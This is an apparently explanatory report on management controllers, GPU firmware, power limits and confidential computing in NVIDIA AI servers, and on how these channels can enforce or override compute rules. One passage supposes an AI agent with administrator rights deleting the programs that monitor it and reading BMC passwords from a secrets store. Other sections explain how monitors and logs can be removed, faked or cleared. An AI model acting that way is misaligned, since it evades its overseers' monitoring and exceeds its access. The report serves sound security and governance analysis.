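# Hardware-level control channels in AI accelerators and their effect on software controls

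## The parts of an AI server and who controls them

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the arithmetic of machine learning much faster than an ordinary processor can. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), a kind of chip first sold for video games, and NVIDIA is the largest maker. Companies mount them in servers, often eight to a server, and connect thousands of these servers to train and run AI models.

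An AI server has a main processor with an operating system, where many of the programs that monitor or restrict the use of AI run. These programs record who used which accelerator, turn away users without permission, or stop a job. A person who gains full control of the operating system can switch them off. The server also contains smaller computers that run their own software outside the operating system, and some have their own power supply and network connection. A hardware-level control channel is a route through one of these smaller computers by which someone can observe, limit or stop an accelerator. The channel can keep a rule in force after an intruder takes over the operating system, but an intruder who takes over the channel can use it to override rules enforced by software on the main processor.

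### From the power cord inward

NVIDIA's DGX B200, an eight-GPU server, is a useful example because its manual lists the parts in detail. It has six 3.3-kilowatt power supplies. Unplugging two of the six power cords lowers the maximum power for each GPU from 1,000 to 800 watts, and unplugging four shuts the system down. The server needs at least three working supplies to boot. With fewer, only the baseboard management controller (BMC) remains available. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board that monitors and updates the rest of the server and controls its power.

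The BMC runs on auxiliary power, a standby supply that is live whenever the server is plugged in. NVIDIA's *Safety*, a chapter of the same documentation, warns technicians that the power button does not cut this supply and that they have to unplug the cords to do so. When the server is in standby, a green light on the front blinks once a second to show that the BMC has booted. The BMC is therefore usually still running when an AI server is "off", even though the main processor and the accelerators are not.

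The main processor in the DGX B200 is a pair of Intel Xeon chips with 56 cores each. Everything that runs on it is *host software*, including the operating system, the drivers that connect the operating system to other devices, the programs, and any hypervisor, which divides a machine into several virtual machines. NVIDIA ships the server with a version of Ubuntu Linux, the GPU driver and a monitoring program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). The GPUs depend on host software because a program on the main processor prepares each job and the driver passes it to them.

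*Firmware* is the software stored in or loaded into a device's own small processors, below the operating system. Cisco's (2026) sample firmware inventory for the UCS C880A M8, a comparable server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs, has 70 entries.

The BMC has its own network socket, and administrators send it commands through Redfish, a standard web interface. This management is *out-of-band*, meaning that it works without the host software, while *in-band* management goes through the host software. Products often offer both. Lenovo's *Management options*, a page about a rack-sized NVIDIA system, lists the BMC for inventory and firmware updates, and separately lists nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that works through the GPU driver, for "in-band monitoring and management of the GPUs". El-Haj-Mahmoud and Lewis (2025), writing for the chip designer Arm and the firmware company Insyde, recommend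 out-of-band management for collecting readings of heat, power and hardware health without disturbing the work on the machine.

The GPUs sit on a separate board, which has its own management controller. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, an early specification (version 0.5), requires this controller. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, wrote it for the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared hardware designs. The controller must offer Redfish over a network connection and send fast-changing readings, such as heat and power, over a "sideband", a set of thin wires separate from the main data connection. The BMC typically finishes finding its devices over these wires before the operating system has booted.

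NVIDIA calls this second controller the HMC, and Cisco lists it as the HGX BMC. In *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu call it the accelerator management controller and place it under the server's main BMC, which gives it commands. They were presenting for a working group of AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so the layout is not specific to one manufacturer.

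The board holds the eight GPUs, each with 180 gigabytes of memory, and two switch chips that connect them. Each GPU contains smaller processors, including the FSP (Foundation Security Processor), which starts first and checks other firmware, and the GSP (GPU System Processor), which does much of the work the driver once did on the host.

The last parts are the network cards. Eight of them connect the GPUs to those in other servers, at up to 400 gigabits per second each. Two more, called BlueField-3s, carry storage traffic and in-band management. A BlueField-3 is a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processors and operating system that can enforce network rules on the host if the operator sets it up to do so. In the cluster design that NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes, the BlueField-3s run in "NIC mode", as ordinary network cards.

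### Who can give orders

The two parties that matter most in daily use are the *operator*, which runs the data centre, and the *tenant*, the customer who rents its machines. The table shows the usual division of authority, though contracts and configurations vary.

| Layer | Who normally gives it orders | Who supplies its code |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplies and cords | Operator | Server maker |
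| Host software | Tenant, if it rents the whole machine; if it rents a virtual machine, the operator keeps the hypervisor | Operating-system publisher; chip maker for the driver |
| BMC | Operator | Server maker |
| Controller on the GPU board (HMC) | Operator, through the BMC | Chip maker |
| Processors inside the GPU | Nobody directly; requests arrive from the driver or the HMC | Chip maker |
| Network cards | Tenant or operator, depending on the mode | Card maker |

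The operator has broad control over the BMC. In Cisco's guide, the server's administrator creates the BMC accounts, chooses the BMC's network address, installs an operating system through it and, where needed, forces the host off. An operator can therefore replace all of a tenant's host software without the tenant's help.

After a server is sold, the server maker and chip makers normally influence it through what they put in updates and which updates they design the hardware to accept. In Cisco's procedure, for example, the administrator downloads a bundle containing new firmware for the BMC, the main processor and the GPUs, then starts the update without Cisco logging in.

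A government usually has no account on any layer, so it acts through the parties that do. For instance, it can order an operator to switch machines off or forbid a chip maker to sell a product without a certain firmware feature. An intruder acquires another party's authority, and the damage depends on which party's it is. Full control of the operating system is a serious breach, but a different one from control of the BMC.

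An AI system running on the server has the permissions of the account it runs under. If a tenant gives an AI agent an administrator account, the agent can delete files and stop programs just as the tenant can, including programs meant to monitor it. That account alone does not give access to the BMC. However, operators also use programs to log in to the BMC automatically. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a program opens a session with the BMC by sending a user name and password, and gets back a token for its later commands. NVIDIA's power-management software, DPS, logs in this way, using a password from the secrets store of Kubernetes, a widely used cluster-management program. An AI system that could read the same store could also open a session. The separation between host software and the BMC therefore depends on how well operators protect the BMC's passwords.

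### Four questions for each component

The answers to four questions determine how useful a component is for enforcing a rule and how dangerous it is to someone who wants to be left alone.

1. Does it run when the host is off, or when an intruder controls the host software?
2. Can someone reach it without the host software?
3. Can it change or stop the accelerator's work without the host software's cooperation?
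4. Can the host software detect or block what it does?

A component's ability to run while the host is off is separate from its ability to run while the host is compromised. A processor inside a GPU, for example, has no power when the GPU is off, but an intruder in the operating system does not automatically control it. This independence is of little use to an operator who can reach the component only through the driver, so access has to be considered separately.

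Observing an accelerator is also different from interfering with it. A temperature sensor only observes, while a low power limit interferes by making a GPU do the same calculations more slowly. On the DGX B200, an administrator can set a power limit for each GPU through the BMC, and NVIDIA's sample reply gives a permitted range of 200 to 1,000 watts.

Whether the host software should be able to detect and block readings and commands depends on who is honest. If it can block a reading, a dishonest tenant can hide. But if it can neither detect nor block a command, an honest tenant gets no warning when the wrong person sends one.

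### Documented functions, vulnerabilities and hidden functions

The claim that someone "can switch off a server remotely" might mean any of three things, each needing different evidence and a different response.

A documented management function is one that the maker describes and expects the operator to use. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists power operations for the whole system and power capping as features of the DGX B200. Remote switch-off by a person with the right account is an ordinary feature of the product, so it makes sense to ask who has that account.

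A vulnerability is a mistake in design, code or configuration that lets someone do something they aren't authorized to do. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* relays a warning from security researchers that intruders could take control of BMCs and might keep it even after the owner reinstalls the operating system. It describes mundane causes, such as old weaknesses in login protection and management interfaces that owners left exposed. The remedies are also mundane: separate networks, better passwords and newer firmware. Often a vulnerability adds no new function to the machine but lets an unauthorized person use a documented one, such as forced power-off.

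A hidden function is one that somebody built in on purpose and concealed from the buyer. To establish that one exists, an investigator has to show both the function and the intent to conceal it, and a vulnerability report alone shows neither. A function's absence from the manual is little evidence either way, because makers leave test features and internal commands out of public documents for ordinary reasons and would also leave out anything they wanted to hide. Somebody can also plant a flaw deliberately, and from the outside it can look exactly like an accident.

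A power cut can look the same from within the host software whether it came through a documented function, a vulnerability, or a function the maker hid, but the remedies differ. The owner can restrict the accounts that use a documented function and can install the maker's fix for a vulnerability. If the maker itself hid the function, the owner could not rely on the maker's next update to remove it.

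### What survives when a tenant deletes the monitor

If an operator rents out a whole DGX B200 and leaves DCGM on it to record how the GPUs are used, a tenant with full rights over the operating system can delete the program.

The operator loses the utilization records and health check results that DCGM collected in-band for each GPU. The tenant could also install a substitute that sends plausible but invented figures, because the operator could see this layer only through software that the tenant controls.

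Deleting a program from the operating system does not affect the BMC's readings or logs, because the BMC gathers the readings on its own processor and sends them out through its own network socket. For each GPU, NVIDIA's Redfish interface returns the current power in watts, the total energy consumed and the temperature. On Cisco's comparable server, the BMC offers 324 sensors, covering such things as fans and power supplies, and keeps separate logs of hardware events and of administrators' logins. The operator can still see that a GPU has drawn close to its maximum power for six days, but cannot tell from the power figure alone whether it was training a model or doing something else.

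This works only if the tenant has no account on the BMC, because anyone with sufficient rights on it can clear the log. Cisco warns administrators that clearing a log can destroy evidence.

NVIDIA's description of the interface does not specify whether every GPU reading continues if the tenant removes the GPU driver along with the monitor. Blocker and colleagues' specification suggests that heat and power readings should continue, since the devices respond on the sideband before any operating system has loaded, but actual products may not follow it. An operator who relies on these readings would have to test this on the actual server. Until then, the operator can follow Cisco's advice for monitoring systems and treat a missing or stale reading as "Unknown", never as "OK", so that any gap in the record gets investigated.

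## Management controllers that run while the host is off

The BMC keeps reporting after a tenant deletes the operator's monitor or shuts down the host, because it shares very little with the host. *Lights Out*, Moore's slide deck on the security of these controllers, describes the BMC as "an always-on server attached to your server". It has its own processor, memory, flash storage and accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux.

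The baseboard management controller (BMC) boots and accepts connections before the main processor has run any code, and it stays on until someone cuts the mains power. Some manufacturers document a way to read registers inside the main processor through the BMC while the host is off.

Reinstalling the operating system writes only to the host's disk. The BMC's firmware, settings and accounts are on a separate flash chip, so a tenant who wipes a rented server's disk before handing it back leaves them unchanged.

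The BMC has several connections to the host. The AST2500, a BMC chip from ASPEED, has links for video, USB and PCIe (the main data connection between a processor and its devices). Through them, a remote administrator can see the host's screen, send it keystrokes and attach a disc image, which the host treats much like a disc in a real drive.

Host software can also send messages to the BMC. On the DGX B200 and B300, NVIDIA provides an internal network link for this, and host programs need a BMC user name and password to use it. But Moore reports that on BMCs running OpenBMC, an open-source BMC operating system, a host administrator can set BMC passwords without a BMC account unless the operator turns on a filter. Without the filter, whoever controls the host's operating system can also take control of the BMC. An operator who relies on the host and the BMC being separate has to check this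 on each model.

### The controller on the GPU board

Server makers buy eight-GPU boards ready-made and install them in their own machines. Each board is almost a complete system, with its own switches, sensors and firmware. Without a controller on the board, each server maker would have to program its BMC to manage every part of every new design. Blocker and colleagues cite this effort as the reason for their specification. The controller manages the parts and presents them to the BMC through Redfish.

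NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray*, a guide to the GB200, expands HMC as "Host Management Controller", a confusing name because the HMC manages the GPUs. The GB200 is a rack-sized system whose trays each hold four GPUs and two CPUs. The HMC in each tray has its own event log, storage and factory settings. Administrators send HMC commands to the BMC's network address, so they don't need a separate connection.

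An administrator can restart the HMC on NVIDIA's GB200, although NVIDIA warns that a forced restart may restart the host or lose data. On the B200 and B300, however, NVIDIA does not support restarting the HMC through Redfish "for security reasons", which it doesn't explain.

The evidence that the HMC runs while the host is off is weaker than for the BMC. The HMC doesn't need the operating system, and Blocker and colleagues expect the management devices to be ready within 60 seconds of power-on, but neither point shows that the HMC has power in standby. NVIDIA's list of B300 measurements includes whether the GPU board has power, so the board can be off while the BMC is on. An operator who needs HMC readings in standby would need to test whether they are available.

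### How a temperature reading gets out

Inside the server, a reading travels over a management bus, which is separate from the fast connections that carry the GPU's work. The bus depends on a few standards:

- I2C connects chips on a board over two wires, and SMBus is a stricter version of it for system management.
- MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol) gives each device an address and carries messages between devices.
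- PLDM (Platform Level Data Model) defines what the messages mean, such as which number is a temperature and in what unit.

In an example from Blocker and colleagues, an accelerator card's controller describes sensor 10 as a temperature sensor for GPU 1, in degrees Celsius, and sensor 20 as one for the link between GPUs. A BMC can therefore label the readings correctly even if it was not programmed for this model of card. The specification requires the card to support temperature and power readings once per second.

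On a full GPU board, the HMC collects the GPU's temperature and passes it to the BMC. It sends the readings over the sideband as well as Redfish because the BMC needs them quickly to control the fans.

Finally, an administrator's program, called a Redfish client, requests a particular GPU's readings from the BMC. In NVIDIA's sample reply for the B200, GPU 0 is at 45.5 degrees and draws 64.342 watts, roughly what an idle GPU would use. These figures are only illustrations. The same reply gives the total energy as both 12,345.67 joules and 1.234 kilowatt-hours, which differ by a factor of about 360.

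The operating system takes no part in these steps. However, the client has to trust the GPU's firmware, the HMC and the BMC, because someone who controlled any of the three could substitute a false reading.

### How a command gets in

A power limit follows the same route in the opposite direction. The client logs in to the BMC and sends a new limit for one GPU, say 700 watts. The BMC passes the request to the HMC, which delivers it to the GPU over the management bus. NVIDIA calls the GPU's end of this channel SMBPBI. In NVIDIA's example, a client that asks for 50 watts gets an error because that is below the permitted minimum.

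In PLDM, an "effecter" is a setting that a controller can change, the counterpart of a sensor. The specification by Blocker and colleagues requires an accelerator card to have an effecter for its total power, and the card's controller to have two more, one for a reset and one for restoring default settings. A power limit for each GPU is optional.

The B200 and later systems also have workload power profiles, which adjust how a GPU uses power for a particular type of job. For each GPU, NVIDIA's interface lists requested profiles separately from those in force, so the client can check whether a request has taken effect.

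### What an administrator can do out-of-band

The table summarises the functions described in NVIDIA's documents for three recent systems. The documents have different purposes, so a function that appears in only one column may exist on the other systems too.

| Function | GB200 | B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensors | Power, energy and temperature of each GPU | The same, plus fans, power supplies and other parts |
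| Cap power | Each GPU, each main processor, or a module that combines them | Each GPU, or a budget for the whole server |
| Update firmware | A bundle of firmware for the GPU board | The GPU board as a unit; the BMC, power supplies and other parts one at a time |
| Change boot settings | Reset the BIOS, the firmware that starts the host, to its defaults | Change BIOS settings and the boot order; attach a disc image |
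| Open the host console | Yes, even when the operating system is not running | Remote keyboard, screen and mouse |
| Manage accounts and logs | Create accounts; clear the BMC's and HMC's logs | Change accounts; read the event log |

The BMC can also turn the host off and on.

The boot settings are among the controller's most powerful functions. On the B200, an administrator can attach a disc image stored on another machine, put it first in the boot order and restart the server from that image instead of the tenant's disk. NVIDIA's example uses its own operating system for these servers, but the procedure isn't specific to it. Changes to BIOS settings take effect only after the administrator turns the power off and on again, so a tenant would at least notice the interruption.

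By default, the B200 and B300 install firmware only if it is newer than the existing version. The administrator can change one setting to force an older version, which is useful if an update causes trouble but could also bring back flaws that the maker had fixed. Checks elsewhere in the server may still reject the older version.

NVIDIA recommends turning on the GB200's hardware write protection after an update, to prevent accidental or unauthorized changes. But the administrator turns it on and off through the same interface as everything else, so it offers little protection against someone who has stolen the administrator's password. Anyone with that password can also clear the logs and securely erase the HMC's storage, including its system journal.

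### What the documents do not show

The out-of-band controls in these documents act on a whole GPU, board or server. None of the documented commands lists the programs running on a GPU, stops one job while leaving another alone, or changes the result of a calculation. None reads a GPU's memory either, so none copies an AI model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training.

An administrator could still get at a model indirectly by using the BMC to start the server from another disk image, then reading any unencrypted weights on the tenant's disks. This is ordinary access through the host, but it doesn't require the tenant's password. Encrypting the disks would help only if the new operating system could not get the keys.

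The documents do not rule out that a BMC could reach a running program's data. According to Moore, researchers showed in 2019 that BMCs in some HPE and Dell servers could read and write part of the host's main memory without the operating system detecting it. That memory is separate from the GPU's, but weights often pass through it on their way to the GPU. The finding applies to older HPE and Dell servers and does not show that BMCs in NVIDIA's current systems can do the same.

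The draft specification by Blocker and colleagues defines Redfish commands that inject an error at a chosen address in an accelerator's memory, so that engineers can test how the system handles faults. These commands are the closest thing to editing a computation. Hardware repairs a correctable error by itself, while an uncorrectable error would probably crash the job. The sender cannot choose the new value in either case, so the commands could disrupt a computation but not steer it. They do not appear in NVIDIA's GB200, B200 or B300 documents.

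### A power limit, worked through

NVIDIA's power-management software, DPS, can give a whole server a power budget and divide it among types of component. NVIDIA's sample policy for the DGX H100 and H200, two older eight-GPU servers, sets a maximum of 10,200 watts for the server and a limit of 5,600 watts for the GPUs. Divided equally, this gives each GPU

5,600 W ÷ 8 = 700 W.

In the same documentation, 700 watts is also the highest limit that an individual GPU accepts, so the sample policy doesn't slow the GPUs. An inspector who only checked that the server had a GPU power limit could mistake this policy for a real restriction.

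A later example in the documentation lowers the GPU limit to 5,000 watts, which would be 625 watts per GPU, about 11 percent below the maximum. However, each policy also gives the GPUs a percentage of the server's budget, which often produces a different limit. According to the B200 and B300 documents, the software generally uses the percentage. The table shows both figures for three of NVIDIA's examples, assuming that the eight GPUs share the power equally.

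| Example | Server maximum | GPU limit | GPU share of budget | Per GPU, by limit | Per GPU, by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200, first policy | 10,200 W | 5,600 W | 75% | 700 W | 956 W |
| H100/H200, updated policy | 9,500 W | 5,000 W | 70% | 625 W | 831 W |
| B200/B300, custom policy | 6,000 W | 5,000 W | 70% | 625 W | 525 W |

If the percentage also sets the limit on the H100, the updated policy has no effect there either, because 831 watts is more than the GPU can accept. In the B200 and B300 example, the percentage gives the stricter limit. The policy alone is therefore not enough to determine how much power a GPU may use. It is safer to read the limit that applies to each GPU, which the BMC also reports.

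A GPU stays within its power limit by lowering its clock speed. Speed usually falls less than power does, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at its fastest clock speeds and so uses disproportionately more power at them. A job that spends much of its time waiting for memory may hardly slow down. But many training jobs make all their GPUs finish each step together, so a limit on one GPU can hold up the others. An operator who wants a particular slowdown would have to measure the limit's effect on the actual job.

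A power cap also can't stop a GPU, since the lowest limit in NVIDIA's examples is 200 watts. A tenant could make up for the cap by running longer or using more GPUs.

### Whether host software can undo the limit

A tenant who controls the operating system can also set a power limit, using the nvidia-smi tool. According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, the GPU applies the lowest of three limits: the maximum from its own firmware, the limit from nvidia-smi and the limit from the out-of-band channel. If the operator sets 500 watts through the BMC, the tenant can reduce the limit to 400 but can't raise it to 700.

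In *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, Enrico describes a Supermicro server whose GPU would not go above 700 watts, whatever he did in the operating system. He then found a second limit in the BMC. After he raised it to 900 watts, he could raise the nvidia-smi limit to 900 as well. This is one user's experience with one machine, but it shows the out-of-band limit holding against a host administrator who was trying to exceed it.

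It also shows that an honest user may struggle to find out who set a limit. Host software can at least detect that a limit exists. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_enforced_power_limit* documents a function that returns the limit in force "after taking into account all limiters". A program could compare this with the limit set on the host and conclude that something else is limiting the GPU.

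Another mechanism, the power brake, slows a GPU through hardware. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about a server with H100 GPUs, says that a drop in performance may mean the brake is active, and that the output of nvidia-smi can show this. A tenant can therefore often detect a slowdown and get some idea of its cause.

The out-of-band limit is only as secure as the BMC. A tenant with a BMC administrator account can raise it, as Enrico did on his machine. So can a tenant on a server where the host can set BMC passwords.

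### Other makers' accelerators

Power limits through the BMC aren't specific to NVIDIA. HPE's *Node Card Power Management* describes supercomputers in which an administrator limits the power of each node, or server, through the BMC's Redfish interface. A separate program collects power readings out-of-band and stores them in a database. HPE notes that an administrator has to enable power limiting first and may need an additional licence, so it may be unavailable on some machines with suitable hardware.

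Sathappan and colleagues list the readings and functions that large data-centre companies want from every GPU maker. They wrote the list for a working group that includes AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs. AMD's boards therefore probably have a similar layout, but its membership does not show which functions a particular AMD product supports or whether that product's power limits combine the way NVIDIA's do.

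There is less evidence about how Google and Amazon manage the chips they design themselves, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google belongs to the same working group, but the group exists to tell GPU suppliers what their large customers need, so Google's membership is not evidence of how it manages its own chips. Amazon is not among the members that Sathappan and colleagues name. Both companies run these chips in their own data centres, so they could build in any management function without publishing an interface for other operators.

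### The state of the shared specifications

Several documents fit together here, and they differ in how finished and how binding they are.

Redfish, the most mature, comes from DMTF, an industry association that publishes standards for managing computers. Products can still lag behind the standard. NVIDIA built the B300's Redfish server to version 1.7.0 of the specification and the 2019 edition of its data definitions, while the documentation for NVIDIA's power-management software refers to version 1.23.0.

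DMTF's *PLDM Accelerator Modeling* (2023) applies PLDM to accelerators. Its editors work at Dell, and its contributors include people from AMD, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and the AI chip maker Groq. The document covers sensors for temperature, power, clock speed, memory errors and general health, and a notification when the accelerator's firmware version changes. Clock speed would usefully supplement power readings because it can show that a GPU is running slowly. But DMTF published the document as an "informational" example for manufacturers to extend, and a company can ignore it and still comply with PLDM.

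The Open Compute Project's specification has stricter requirements, but version 0.5 is unfinished. Blocker and colleagues leave debug log transfer to a future standard and postpone describing manufacturer-specific events. They want manufacturers to use the DMTF standards as far as possible, but accept that some readings will need private message formats. The specification includes a common envelope for these messages and leaves the contents to each manufacturer. An outside inspector could therefore tell that a message had been sent but not be able to interpret it.

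The same working group has produced a version 1.0.0 baseline profile, a machine-readable list of the Redfish functions that a GPU board must, should or may provide. Sathappan and colleagues describe a tool that automatically compares a product with this list, and say that deciding what to make mandatory was one of the difficulties. The tool can check that a board has a power reading in the right place and format, but it isn't designed to detect false readings. Anyone who wants to use the interface to enforce a rule would have to address that problem separately.

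### The four questions for the BMC and HMC

| Question | BMC | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run when the host is off, or when an intruder controls the host software? | Yes, while the server has mains power. On some models the intruder may be able to take over the BMC as well. | It works without the operating system. Whether it has power in standby may depend on the product. |
| Can someone reach it without the host software? | Yes, over a network, with a BMC account. | Yes, through the BMC. |
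| Can it change or stop the accelerator's work without the host software's cooperation? | Yes. It can limit a GPU's power, turn the host off or start a different operating system. | It can slow a GPU by passing on a power limit. |
| Can the host software detect or block what it does? | It can detect a power limit but not raise it, and it can't refuse a forced power-off. Sensor readings bypass it, so it has no obvious way to notice them. | The same applies to power limits and sensor readings. |

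## Processors and firmware inside the accelerator

Most of a GPU is memory and arithmetic units for the tenant's calculations, but it also contains several small processors that start the chip, check its firmware and manage its power, which includes applying power limits from the BMC. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* calls the older ones Falcon cores. Newer ones use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Both kinds run NVIDIA's firmware, not the tenant's programs.

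According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, work is moved from the driver into the GPU because a processor there can reach the hardware with less delay. Security is another reason, since anyone who controls the operating system can alter the driver.

### What each processor does

The relevant NVIDIA designs, from oldest to newest, are Turing, Ampere (the A100), Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

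The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the internal root of trust in Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so users have to assume it works correctly. The FSP also gives access to settings such as memory error correction. Each setting has one value for the current session and another that takes effect at the next start.

The GSP prepares the hardware and allocates resources at the driver's request while the GPU is in use.

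SEC2 is a security engine. On Ampere, it checks the GSP's firmware at startup. On Hopper, its main role is in confidential-computing mode, which protects a tenant's data from the operator. In that mode, it decrypts data, checks that nobody has altered commands, and wipes memory.

The power-management unit (PMU) is the least documented of the four. On Ampere, it runs part of the GPU's initialization after a reset. The kernel documentation does not identify which processor applies a power limit from the BMC.

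### From power-on to the first job

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts in this order:

1. Power reaches the GPU. Some boards have a separate security chip, which starts first and checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP runs code from its boot ROM, a memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. This code checks the FSP's firmware as well. The host's main processor takes no part.
3. The operating system loads the GPU driver, which waits until the FSP has finished starting.
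4. The driver puts the GSP's firmware in the host's main memory. It sends the FSP a message with the location and signature of the first part, a loader called the FMC.
5. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
6. The loader copies the GSP's main firmware, GSP-RM, into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
7. The driver then operates the GPU largely by sending requests to GSP-RM.

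According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, the separate security chip controls the flash memory that holds the firmware and can report on that memory's contents out-of-band (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*).

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reports 1,588 types of command in the interface between the driver and GSP-RM. It also reports signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. The kernel documentation gives SEC2 no role in starting either Hopper or Blackwell, so the startup sequence may vary among Blackwell models.

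### Signatures and rollback protection

A digital signature lets a chip check who approved a piece of firmware. NVIDIA computes a hash of the firmware file, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the private key. If an intruder changes the firmware, its hash no longer matches the signature and the chip will not run it.

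The driver's message to the FSP contains the hash, the signature and the public key. An intruder could sign altered firmware with a different private key and send the matching public key. The signature check therefore works only if the chip can verify that the public key is NVIDIA's. Chip designers often solve this by permanently storing a hash of the correct key in the chip, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe how NVIDIA does it.

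A signature also stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the firmware. Suppose NVIDIA signs version 1, finds a security flaw and releases version 2. An intruder who controls the host could load version 1 again and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by making the chip reject versions that the maker has withdrawn.

The chip has to keep its record of withdrawn firmware versions where the host can't rewrite it. In the talk *Hopper Confidential Computing*, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, list fuses for this purpose in the H100. A fuse is an element that a chip can change only once. The BMC setting that permits older firmware shouldn't be able to override this record.

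NVIDIA introduced firmware revocation with Turing and Ampere, but these sources don't cover how soon NVIDIA revokes a flawed version. The GPU still accepts that version until NVIDIA revokes it. NVIDIA has a reason to revoke sparingly, because owners can't go back to a revoked version if newer firmware causes trouble.

### What still depends on the host

The FSP needs only power to start, but the GSP's main firmware, GSP-RM, comes with the driver and is stored on the host's disk. If nobody loads a driver, the FSP finishes starting and waits, while GSP-RM never runs. An "independent processor" in this sense has its own circuits and code but may still rely on the host to deliver that code.

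The host also influences which firmware version runs. NVIDIA tells users of the open-source driver to pair it with GSP firmware from the same release, according to a notice reproduced in an update by the Linux distribution Debian. An administrator who installs an older driver therefore gets older GSP firmware too, unless NVIDIA has revoked it.

This dependence matters less for some rules than for others. Suppose NVIDIA added a limit to GSP-RM on how many GPUs can work together. A hostile administrator couldn't remove the limit from the signed file, and refusing to load the file would leave the GPU unusable. The administrator's best option would be to load an older signed version without the limit. If NVIDIA had revoked all of those versions, the limit would hold even though the host delivers the firmware.

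A rule that requires the GSP to report something is easier to defeat. Gu and colleagues describe the GSP as communicating only with the driver, so a hostile host could discard its reports. Signing the reports would make forgeries detectable but wouldn't prevent the host from discarding them.

### Whether the GSP can still be switched off

A rule in GSP-RM would also fail if the administrator could run the GPU without it. On some GPUs this still appears possible.

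In 2024, NVIDIA's version 550 Linux driver used the GSP by default on certain models, including the A100 and H100, and an administrator could turn it off with a driver setting. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* documents the same setting for version 575. The GSP firmware chapter for the newer version 595 FreeBSD driver also documents an equivalent setting, although the GSP is now the default on Turing and all later designs.

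However, the setting works only with the proprietary version of NVIDIA's driver modules, which run in the core of the operating system. The open-source version can't work without the GSP. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, Tianxiang describes using the setting with the open-source modules and finding the GSP still active. A reply explained that only the proprietary modules can run without it. In another post, *GT 1030 not supported by the 580 kernel driver*, a user reports that the open-source module rejected an older graphics card because the card had no GSP. Turning the setting off didn't help.

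NVIDIA's list of supported hardware therefore settles most of the question:

| GPU design | Open-source modules | Proprietary modules |
|---|---|---|
| Turing to Hopper | Need the GSP | Have a documented setting to turn it off |
| Blackwell and later | Need the GSP | Do not support these GPUs |

Confidential-computing mode also requires the open modules, so an H100 in that mode needs the GSP. On an H100 in ordinary mode, an administrator could install the proprietary modules and try the setting. NVIDIA documents the setting for the driver as a whole, so anyone relying on the GSP to enforce a rule on a Hopper GPU would need to test the setting on that model.

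Turning off the GSP moves its work back to the main processor. It doesn't turn off the FSP, which starts before the driver.

Writing a new driver doesn't avoid NVIDIA's firmware either. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nouveau, a separate open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs, can also load and use GSP-RM. The modules' source code is public, but much of their work is sending requests to a closed-source program.

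### What these processors can reach

Falcon cores have a small engine for direct memory access (DMA), which copies data without involving the main processor. It can copy to and from the GPU's memory and the host's main memory. A protection circuit restricts which addresses the engine can use.

Firmware's access to the chip also depends on its privilege level. According to the kernel documentation, firmware at the highest of three levels can access "pretty much everything on the chip", presumably including the clocks. GSP-RM runs at the middle level on Ampere. The documentation covers Ampere and earlier designs, but most of it should also hold for later ones, according to the same source.

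On the host, an IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), a circuit between main memory and devices such as GPUs and network cards, limits which memory the GPU can reach. The operating system or hypervisor gives it a table of the addresses that each device may use. When the GPU tries to read an address in its table, the IOMMU translates that address into an actual location in memory. It blocks requests for any other address.

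On a machine with several tenants, the hypervisor uses this table to confine each GPU to the memory of its tenant's virtual machine. If the operator has configured the IOMMU correctly, a GPU with malicious firmware can't read another tenant's main memory.

The IOMMU restricts the GPU's access to host memory but has no effect inside the GPU. A model's weights have to be in GPU memory during a job, where sufficiently privileged firmware could read them. The driver must also give the GPU access to some host memory for the job to run. Because the operator's hypervisor writes the IOMMU's translation table, the IOMMU does not protect a tenant from the operator.

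### How confidential-computing mode changes who has to be trusted

In ordinary use, the hypervisor can read all of a tenant's memory on both the host and the GPU. Confidential-computing mode removes this access. The tenant's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts. The processor must support this through a feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

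The GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reading it. Data inside this region isn't encrypted, because the GPU has to calculate with it. To move data in, the driver encrypts it and places it in a shared part of the host's memory. The GPU then copies it from there and decrypts it. The IOMMU and the main processor together prevent the GPU from accessing the virtual machine's private memory.

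| Party or component | In ordinary mode | In confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's hypervisor | Can read the tenant's data | Can't read protected data, but can stop the machine |
| BMC | Can read detailed information about the GPU | Can read only basic health information about the GPU |
| Tenant's virtual machine and driver | Can read the tenant's data | Can read the tenant's data and holds the encryption keys |
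| Firmware from the chip makers | Needs to work correctly | Needs to work correctly, and also has to keep the operator out |

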